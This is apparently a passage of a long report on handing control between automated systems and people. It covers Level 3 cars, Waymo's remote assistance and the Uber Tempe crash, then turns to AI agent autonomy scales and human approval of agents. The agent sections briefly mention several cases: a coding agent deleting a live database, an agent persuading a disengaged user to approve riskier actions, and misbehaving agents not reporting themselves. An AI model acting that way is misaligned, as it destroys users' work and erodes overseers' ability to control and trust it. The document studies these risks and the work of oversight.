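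Suppose that all 65 cars on offer in California had sold, and that each covered 1,000 miles a year (an invented figure) with Drive Pilot switched on. If Drive Pilot crashed as often as Urmson's American drivers, about once every 100,000 miles, the 65 cars would have a 52% chance of a year without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that Drive Pilot crashed less often, they would need to drive about 300,000 miles without a crash, which would take more than four and a half years.

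The German fleet was probably larger and would have reached that distance sooner. But the comparison would be unfair, because Urmson's figure covers all kinds of driving, while these cars used their systems on simple roads at low speeds. A good record in traffic jams also wouldn't show that people can take over at 130 km/h.

Counting takeovers would be more informative than counting crashes. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must record enough data to reconstruct interactions between the driver and the system. Mercedes and BMW could use these records to find out how often customers let the ten seconds run out, and whether they responded more slowly after months of ownership. Researchers can't learn that from the simulator studies. A few hundred regular users could produce the 3,000 or so takeovers needed for a convincing test within weeks, if the car handed back control every time a jam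 cleared.

### A second attempt at higher speed

WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still working on Level 3, developing a system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h) that will need backup systems for steering, braking and power. In the US, Mercedes also faces a separate approval process in each state.

A faster system would be worth more to customers, because the commuter could keep reading after the jam cleared. She would also get fewer takeover requests. But each would come after a longer break from driving, when she had less recent practice, and at a higher speed, which would leave her less time to start braking. The new system would therefore test Google's and Ford's objection much better than the old one.

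China is introducing Level 3 cautiously, despite talk in its media of a "Year of Level 3". In December 2025, the government approved two electric saloons, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, for conditional use on public roads. Wu (2025) reported in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* that the systems could operate only in congested traffic in Chongqing and Beijing, without changing lanes. The Arcfox can go up to 80 km/h on designated roads. S&P Global notes that China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. Keeping a hand on the wheel might save a moment in a takeover, but the driver would still have to work out what was happening on the road.

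All About Industries' *ADAS Level 3 China Allows Autonomous Driving* quotes an engineer at an official research centre who described the approvals as a way to test commercial use in pilot projects. By October 2026 the authorities were working on a second batch and had introduced mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

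That month, Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei and collect data there. Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026) reported that the company wants the technology to be ready by 2027. The permit is weak evidence of how customers will behave, especially if Volkswagen's own staff are in the driver's seat.

General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off motorway driving in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and later on its pickups. Ford is aiming for the same year. In *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026), the analyst Sam Abuelsamid argues that customers will be more willing to pay once they no longer have to watch the road. The German experience doesn't contradict this, because the cars involved let drivers look away mainly in slow traffic. As part of its research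 on drivers, GM has also measured the eye movements, sweating and signs of stress of hundreds of volunteers in its simulator.

GM, which defended the handoff in 2017, now rejects the Level 3 label. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, "We are not developing L3 autonomy" (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't, and says GM intends to skip it. Google reached a similar position more than a decade earlier.

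Whether the Cadillac will fit that description depends on what it does when nobody responds. Reports on the original 2025 plan said a person would still have to handle motorway exits and complex city streets. The car could still be Level 4 if it can always stop safely when the person doesn't take over. GM's test cars have backup steering, braking and power, which would help them do so. If the finished car needs the driver to take over after some failures, it will be Level 3 under SAE's definitions.

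## What do humans still do in the cars that skipped Level 3?

Employees called safety drivers supervise self-driving cars from the driver's seat while companies test them. Once the cars carry passengers, remote assistance staff give the cars guidance on request but don't drive them. Skipping Level 3 created these jobs, but it removed the need for a customer to take over at short notice. Most of the evidence on these jobs comes from Waymo, though the best-documented failure of a safety driver comes from Uber.

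### Testing with a person at the wheel

Waymo's cars drove more than 20 million miles on public roads between 2009 and 2020. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a trained operator sat in the driver's seat for most of those miles, ready to take over. Waymo had given up on having commuters supervise its cars, but it paid operators to do so for more than a decade.

The two positions are compatible. An employer needs its drivers only until the car can drive alone, and meanwhile it can select and train them, limit their hours, watch them and fire them. A carmaker has little of that power over its customers. But these powers help only if the company uses them, and Uber mostly didn't.

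### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
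|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
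| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked her throughout, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross the road outside a crossing.

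Uber held back emergency braking for one second because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. The safety driver was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the system did not alert her when the second began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the woman. That was too late for anyone to react, so in practice the safety driver had to notice the failure herself.

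She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in about the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

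The safety driver had completed at least three weeks of training and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier. Investigators found no evidence that she was tired and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

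About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two employees per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining employee, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and they may have missed others.

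When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited each driver to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These are sensible measures, though Ford's engineers had struggled to stay aware of the road even with a colleague watching them.

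### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo already had a fatigue programme for its safety drivers in 2020 and published a fuller version, *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, in 2022. Its three parts are preventing fatigue, monitoring drivers for it, and reducing the risk when it occurs. Waymo designed the framework for testing Level 4 cars but considers it relevant to lower levels too. Axios noted in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that the framework appeared just as Tesla was releasing a new test version of Full Self-Driving to untrained owners.

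The framework is a proposal, not evidence that Waymo's safety drivers were more alert than Uber's. It describes fatigue at the wheel as an unsolved problem worldwide. Preventing fatigue would not have been enough in Tempe, where the safety driver was rested but chose to watch a programme.

### How a Waymo asks for help

Once Waymo removes the safety driver, people help the car only from outside. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Waymo's head of operations described the process in a reply letter (McNamara, 2026).

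Suppose the commuter takes a Waymo home, and it comes up behind a lorry that may be parked or about to move. The car sends a request, and software assigns it to an available human agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, it finds an answer before the agent replies.

If it doesn't, the agent might tell the car that the lorry is parked, or suggest a path around it. The reply arrives within seconds on average. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect and can reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. After helping one car, the agent returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

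This differs from a takeover request in what the person has to do and in what happens if they do nothing.

| | Takeover request in a Level 3 car | Request for remote assistance at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Drive the car | Answer a question or suggest a path |
| Who drives during the wait | The system, for a limited time | The system |
| Who avoids a collision after the reply | The person | The system |
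| If nobody replies | Depends on the car; the UN rule requires it to stop | The car resolves the problem or pulls over |

Waymo's cars count as Level 4 because they don't depend on a human's reply. Waymo says they can find a place to pull over if they lose the connection. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) makes the same commitment for Aurora's driverless lorries, which should pull off the road safely if no one answers.

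Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though a specialist team in the US has a tool that can move a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the team had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators control a car directly, starting from a standstill and at limited speed.

Waymo's agents also avoid the vigilance problem, because they don't watch cars and wait for something to go wrong. But like a Level 3 driver, they have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, and their answers can be wrong. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) mentions a few safety incidents related to remote agents, including one in which a Waymo drove past a school bus in Austin. A car can reject a path that its sensors show is blocked, but it is less able to catch a wrong answer about what a scene means, because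 that is what it was unsure about when it requested help.

### About 70 agents for 3,000 cars

McNamara told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. They support more than 3,000 cars, which together provide over 400,000 trips and drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, although not every car is on the road at once. For each hour an agent works, the fleet completes about 34 trips and 340 miles.

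These figures rule out someone secretly driving each car, but they don't show how much help the cars need, because Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret. McNamara argued that the raw number isn't material to understanding the system's performance, since the car resolves most requests itself, and said that requests per mile had fallen. Without the number, outsiders can't check this or tell how far the service could continue if the agents were unavailable.

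Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the industry's "stunning lack of transparency" and found that safety practices varied widely between companies. It also argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. That is reasonable, because a safety driver can immediately correct a bad suggestion.

### When many cars ask at once

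A shared pool of agents works if cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that this was safe.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals that day. It also acknowledges that a sharp rise in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought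 them back to its depots in waves.

A queue of requests can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car asks for help once every half-hour, which makes 100 requests a minute. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute and keep up. But if 1,000 cars ask within the same minute, the last one waits about seven minutes. Cars block junctions while they wait, even though each agent is working as well as before.

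Level 3 cars wouldn't have had this problem, because each has its own fallback-ready user. If a thousand cars request a takeover at once, every driver can respond, though some will do so slowly or badly.

In its account, Waymo mentions congestion but no crashes. The cars' ability to stop without help probably kept the delays from becoming more dangerous, but a stationary car can still block an ambulance. Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they no longer suited a fleet of this size.

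### Fewer injuries, and a ban from the freeways

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo calculates its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

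An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million Waymo miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). This doesn't conflict with Waymo's own percentage, which covers only crashes with injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that the result was less favourable in Austin.

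Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the gap would disappear only if human drivers' true crash rate were less than a third of the study's estimate.

Crash rates don't capture every kind of failure. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). They hit nothing, and nobody was hurt. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

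California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the second time that year that the company had halted freeway trips in California over safety problems.

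A remote agent can help only if the car requests it. If the cars failed to recognise the closure, nothing would have triggered a request, and a Level 3 car with the same blind spot would not have issued a takeover request either. An attentive Level 2 driver might have seen the barriers and braked. Skipping Level 3 therefore does not solve the problem of failures that the car doesn't report, and it removes the person who might have noticed them. However, the company and the regulator can respond to a few incidents by taking every car off the freeway, which would be much harder with cars that customers own.

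### What Waymo's record can't settle

The record shows that a company can skip Level 3 and run a large driverless service with fewer crashes than human drivers have, but skipping it doesn't guarantee that result. Ford also skipped Level 3 and never launched its driverless car. Waymo's figures cover only driverless miles, so they leave out anything that happened while safety drivers were at the wheel. A full account of skipping Level 3 would have to include the risks of testing, including the Tempe crash.

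Waymo's record also can't show that Level 3 would have been more dangerous, because no Level 3 fleet of similar size exists. The German systems worked in slow motorway traffic, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo also owns and maintains its cars and can change overnight where they drive. Even if companies published crash rates for both kinds of car, any difference could come from the roads or the maintenance as much as from the handoff.

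A fair test would compare the two on the same roads at the same speeds, over tens of millions of miles. Ford's planned eyes-off cars could provide data for one side of the comparison after 2028, if Ford publishes it. Waymo could provide data for the other side only if California lets it back onto the freeway or it resumes freeway trips elsewhere.

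## Which levels of AI autonomy assume that a person can step in?

Most of the middle levels assume that a person can step in, and so does the top level of Google DeepMind's scale. At these levels a person has to supervise the AI, answer its questions, approve its actions or take over its work. But the three main scales don't specify how quickly the person must respond, and they mostly leave open what the AI should do if nobody responds. Driving regulators specify both, and a draft scale for banks comes closest to doing the same.

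### Three scales with similar numbers

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out Google DeepMind's scale, first released in 2023 and last revised in September 2025. The scale grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A separate set of six autonomy levels describes how people and AI share the work. The paper cites SAE's driving levels as a precedent, because that standard scale made it easier to discuss policy and progress.

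*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale to AI agents in general. It uses "principal" for whoever directs the agent, usually a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the AI can do | Feng and colleagues: role of the user |
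|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Only what the principal dictates | No such level |
| 1 | Tool for minor sub-tasks | One automated task | Operator, who directs the work |
| 2 | Consultant, when a person asks | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control | Collaborator, who shares the work |
| 3 | Collaborator, on equal terms | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Consultant, who gives advice |
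| 4 | Expert, which leads while a person guides it | All tasks in certain circumstances | Approver, who clears obstacles and permits actions |
| 5 | Agent, fully autonomous | All tasks without oversight | Observer, who has an off-switch |

Even the shared words are unreliable. The consultant is the AI in the first scale and the user in the third.

### Autonomy as a design choice

A more capable AI doesn't have to work with more autonomy. Morris and colleagues write that new capabilities "unlock" ways of working but don't determine which one people choose. They argue that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation for lessons, driving tests or pleasure, or when extreme weather makes the sensors unreliable. Driving without automation in extreme weather assumes a capable human driver, but by then most people might have had little practice,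 as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

Feng and colleagues make the same argument with one imaginary agent. Its abilities, AI model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and only the user's involvement changes. In each case, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, they agree on a plan and divide the tasks. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it asks only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

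Some developers already treat autonomy as a setting. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computing workflows, with settings called assist, approve and autopilot. The default is approve, which lets an agent read logs and edit files in the user's project freely, but requires it to get permission before submitting a workflow or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot.

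Incident reports suggest that such settings affect what people can do when something goes wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people were involved in each of the AI's contributions and when the AI took the lead, but people's options differed. In 2023, a journalist could close the window when a chatbot declared its love for him. In 2025, a company founder found out what Replit's coding agent had done only after it had deleted a live database.

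Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently depending on how a company deploys it. That is plausible, but the incidents involve different products and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of autonomy.

Developers can't choose a level entirely freely, though. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) points out that SAE's Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback, not in driving skill. But a system can take on that responsibility only if it has the capability to reach a safe state by itself. A developer whose system can't do this may choose a lower level and make a person the fallback. Whether that person can do the job then depends on human abilities, which the developer can't change by picking a level.

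### Levels that need someone to watch

At level A.2 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the principal "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time", which is close to the job of a Level 2 driver. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at this level, partly because people had to verify its output. But a chatbot's user can take time to check an answer, while a driver has to take over in a moving car, so the same level covers jobs with very different demands.

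*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its six levels for agents that manage and analyse data on SAE's. It calls its L3 "Conditional Autonomy", a familiar name that can obscure the person's role. At SAE's Level 3 the person can stop watching, but at this L3 people supervise the agent and review its plans and results while it plans and runs the whole analysis. By SAE's definitions this is nearer to Level 2, and the supervision ends only at the paper's L4.

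Supervision can also increase with autonomy, which it doesn't do on SAE's scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They reason, sensibly, that an independent agent can make a wider range of decisions without guidance. But the vigilance research suggests that people doing this monitoring will miss some failures. Automated monitoring might avoid this.

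At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, and has to notice from the logs that something is wrong. The researchers list two open questions, which are what monitoring tools the user needs and what happens after someone presses the switch. The second matters because stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database could leave it unusable.

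### Levels that need someone to answer

Morris and colleagues say that even their definition of Level 5, "fully autonomous AI", implicitly assumes a system that acts in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight and "knows when to consult humans". They think Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI has learned when to ask for help, and they want tests of AGI to include this ability. The AI must be able to predict how well it will do at a task, because it won't ask for help if it overestimates its chances.

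Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 resembles SAE's Level 4 in name and number, but the two levels assign the backup role differently. An A.4 agent can do all its tasks alone in certain circumstances and is otherwise overseen by the principal, whereas an SAE Level 4 car is its own backup. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of A.4 is a Waymo, which is a Level 4 car and so does more than A.4 requires. They also give "aberrant behaviour" as a reason for oversight but don't specify who would notice it, and a misbehaving agent may not report itself.

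At level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent contacts the user only when it can't continue, needs a password, or needs permission for an action with serious consequences. Suppose the commuter gives the research agent in Feng and colleagues' example its task at the office and then goes into a meeting. If the agent needs an access key for an analysis tool, it asks her for one. If she can't supply it, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool, which changes the result. Later it asks her to confirm the report's format and waits for her confirmation before writing the report.

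Two other scales follow SAE's Level 3 more closely. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) defines a level 3 agent as fully autonomous in some conditions, though it "might ask the human to take over". Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. The surgeon would have to be nearby and quickly work out what had gone wrong, but Mirsky gives no response time.

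*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), adapts SAE's scale for banks and other financial firms. It defines five tiers, T0 to T4, partly by who or what provides the fallback. A T3 agent handles a whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. For example, an agent that looks for suspicious trades might close low-scoring alerts itself and escalate any that involve a restricted security. Hsu and colleagues write that the risk lies in this handoff.

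At T4, the system itself must reach a tested safe state, as far as possible, and a person is told afterwards. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback. Google and Ford made much the same argument for skipping Level 3.

### Time limits and unanswered requests

The table below covers levels at which the AI does a substantial part of the work. It leaves out the lower levels, where a person starts each action. "Not stated" means the researchers give no general rule. For comparison, the first row shows the UN rule for Level 3 cars.

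| Level | Who notices the problem? | Who must act? | How much time do they have? | What happens if nobody responds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car under the UN rule | Car | Driver | Usually at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop | Car stops itself |
| Morris and colleagues, 3 | Either, by implication | Either | Not stated | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, 4 | Not stated | Person guides the AI or does sub-tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
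| Morris and colleagues, 5 | AI | Person, when the AI consults them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.2 | Person, by implication | Person | None in reserve: ready "at any time" | Not stated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.3 | AI, by implication | Person gives input | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.4 | Not stated | Person resumes oversight | Not stated | Not stated |
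| Feng and colleagues, 2 | Either | Either; user can take control | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feng and colleagues, 3 | Mainly the agent | User gives feedback | Not stated | Not stated |
| Feng and colleagues, 4 | Agent | User approves or supplies what is missing | Not stated | No rule; in the example, the agent waits or changes its plan |
| Feng and colleagues, 5 | User, from logs | User, with the off-switch | Not stated | Agent carries on |
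| Luo and colleagues, L3 | Person, by implication | Person | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mirsky, L3 | Agent | Person takes over | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hsu and colleagues, T2 | Person | Person approves each important action | Not stated | Agent pauses, by implication |
| Hsu and colleagues, T3 | Agent | Person takes over | Testers measure it; no limit | Testers record what the agent does |
| Hsu and colleagues, T4 | System | System | Does not apply | System goes to a safe state |

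The gaps are partly reasonable. SAE doesn't set a takeover time either, and the ten seconds come from a UN regulation for one kind of vehicle on one kind of road. A general scale has to cover both a surgeon and someone waiting for a report, so no single takeover time could fit. But none of the three main scales requires developers to state a response time and a default action, which the researchers could still have included.

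Hsu and colleagues go furthest in proposing what to measure. For T3, they would record how long a person takes to acknowledge a request, how long the person takes to gain "competent control", and what the agent does in the meantime. Like the driving researchers, they distinguish reacting quickly from taking over well. They want minimum results set before testing begins, but they don't propose a minimum for response time.

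Agents that need permission usually wait for it by default. A *PegasusAI Studio* agent, for example, waits for a yes or a no. Under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for controlling companies' AI agents, an agent whose request times out either ends the task or puts it on hold, and each organisation decides the details.

Waiting for a person is safer for most office software than for a car on a motorway, but it can still do harm. For example, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* would require human approval to permanently block a bank account. If a fraud is under way, money can keep leaving the account until someone answers.

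Engineers considered deadlines for human intervention long before there were AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's levels back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. At one level of a version published in 2000, the computer carries out an action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. An agent waiting on a permission prompt, by contrast, does not act until the person approves. Two systems with "human approval" could therefore do opposite things when the person doesn't respond.

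Feng and colleagues propose a test that could reveal what an agent does by default when its user is absent. A tester first gives the agent a task with no help, then adds approvals, advice and other involvement over several rounds until the agent reaches a target score. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. The first round would show whether the agent stops, waits or carries on when nobody responds. An agent that asked for approval, got no answer and finished anyway would count as level 5.

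The later rounds are less informative about people because the agent has a user standing by to help, who may be another AI. The test measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether a busy person would provide it.

### Which level is closest to SAE's Level 3?

Mirsky's L3 and Hsu and colleagues' T3 are the closest matches to Level 3 driving, because the agent does the whole task until it asks a person to take over. T3 is the closer one, since its definition also names the fallback. Among the three main scales, Feng and colleagues' level 4 comes closest, because its approver, like a fallback-ready user, can do something else until the agent asks for them.

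The commuter in her Level 3 car has to take the wheel, whereas the approver answers a question and the agent carries on, which is more like Waymo's remote assistance. At level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user may have no way to take control and can only pause the agent or ask for changes. Users can take over directly at level 2, where they have been working alongside the agent and already know something about the state of the task. They are probably better prepared for a handoff than a driver who has been reading a book.

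Anyone who matched the scales by number would miss this, because they would compare a driver who is reading in a Level 3 car with an equal partner in Morris and colleagues' scale, a supervisor in Luo and colleagues' and an adviser in Feng and colleagues'. A regulator who copied safeguards from Level 3 cars to "level 3" agents could overlook the level 4 agents whose users have stopped paying attention.

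*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. This resembles the confusion between Level 2 and Level 3 cars.

### When approval becomes a formality

Feng and colleagues recognise that their level 4 depends on the user's attention. They ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", in which a disengaged user approves actions without considering them. They also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit this and gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions. Even a careful user can't help if the agent doesn't recognise that an action is serious enough to need approval.

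They also warn against overstating the difference between levels 4 and 5. Suppose one agent can earn money entirely on its own and another can do so once a user clicks "approve". They argue that the two pose similar risks in practice, but a safety test that only lets agents work without a user would rate the second as less dangerous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses these five levels to help sort agents by risk, and higher levels get stricter controls. If users approve everything, a level 4 agent may need controls as strict as a level 5 agent's.

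Hsu and colleagues would account for this problem in the classification itself. At T2 a person approves every important action, but a bank can't claim that tier just because its software displays a permission prompt. Its records must show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Testers would also insert harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them, and would block those actions before they take effect. If reviewers approve by reflex, the deployment would be classified as T3.

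SAE takes the opposite approach, since a Level 3 car stays at Level 3 even when its driver is asleep. Classifying by evidence gives a bank a reason to check whether its reviewers are paying attention. But T3 seems wrong for a deployment whose reviewers fail that check, because a T3 agent relies on a person to respond well when it asks for help. Unless the system can reach a safe state by itself, it has no dependable fallback. Hsu and colleagues have a separate status, U, for agents whose fallback or limits nobody has specified, which would describe this case more accurately.

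The scheme also needs a way to tell careful approval from reflex. A reviewer who approves 99 out of 100 proposals may be careless, or those 99 proposals may have been right. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds still need field testing and that employers could misuse the records to punish staff.

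## Do people who supervise AI agents step in when it matters?

People who supervise AI agents often step in to redirect the work, but they may also approve most of the dangerous actions that appear among routine ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted a clearly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 people, and only 13.6% of them refused it, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Hsu and colleagues want banks to run this kind of check, using planted errors. Records of ordinary work look more encouraging, but they don't show what share of harmful actions people catch.

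### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for approval by default before every file change and every command. Users could also let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval.

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Claude. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts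 working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because newcomers and experienced users object in different ways. Someone who approves each action can refuse one they dislike, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Under auto-approval there is no prompt to refuse, so the user has to interrupt instead. The same objection may therefore count as a refusal from a newcomer and as an interruption from an experienced user.

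A rough calculation suggests this is only part of the explanation. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and every session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% under auto-approval. That difference seems too large. Experienced users probably also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, or have learned when the agent is likely to go wrong. Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

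Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent in some form. That is fair, since people can't interrupt work they aren't watching. But they usually interrupt for ordinary reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by cause, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include stopping a harmful action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

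Users also have to be watching at the right moment to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long, since vigilance research has found that attention declines over much shorter periods.

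The agent can also start the handoff. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

For agents built by other companies, the share of actions with some form of human involvement fell from 87% in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample.

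### What a 97% approval rate can't show

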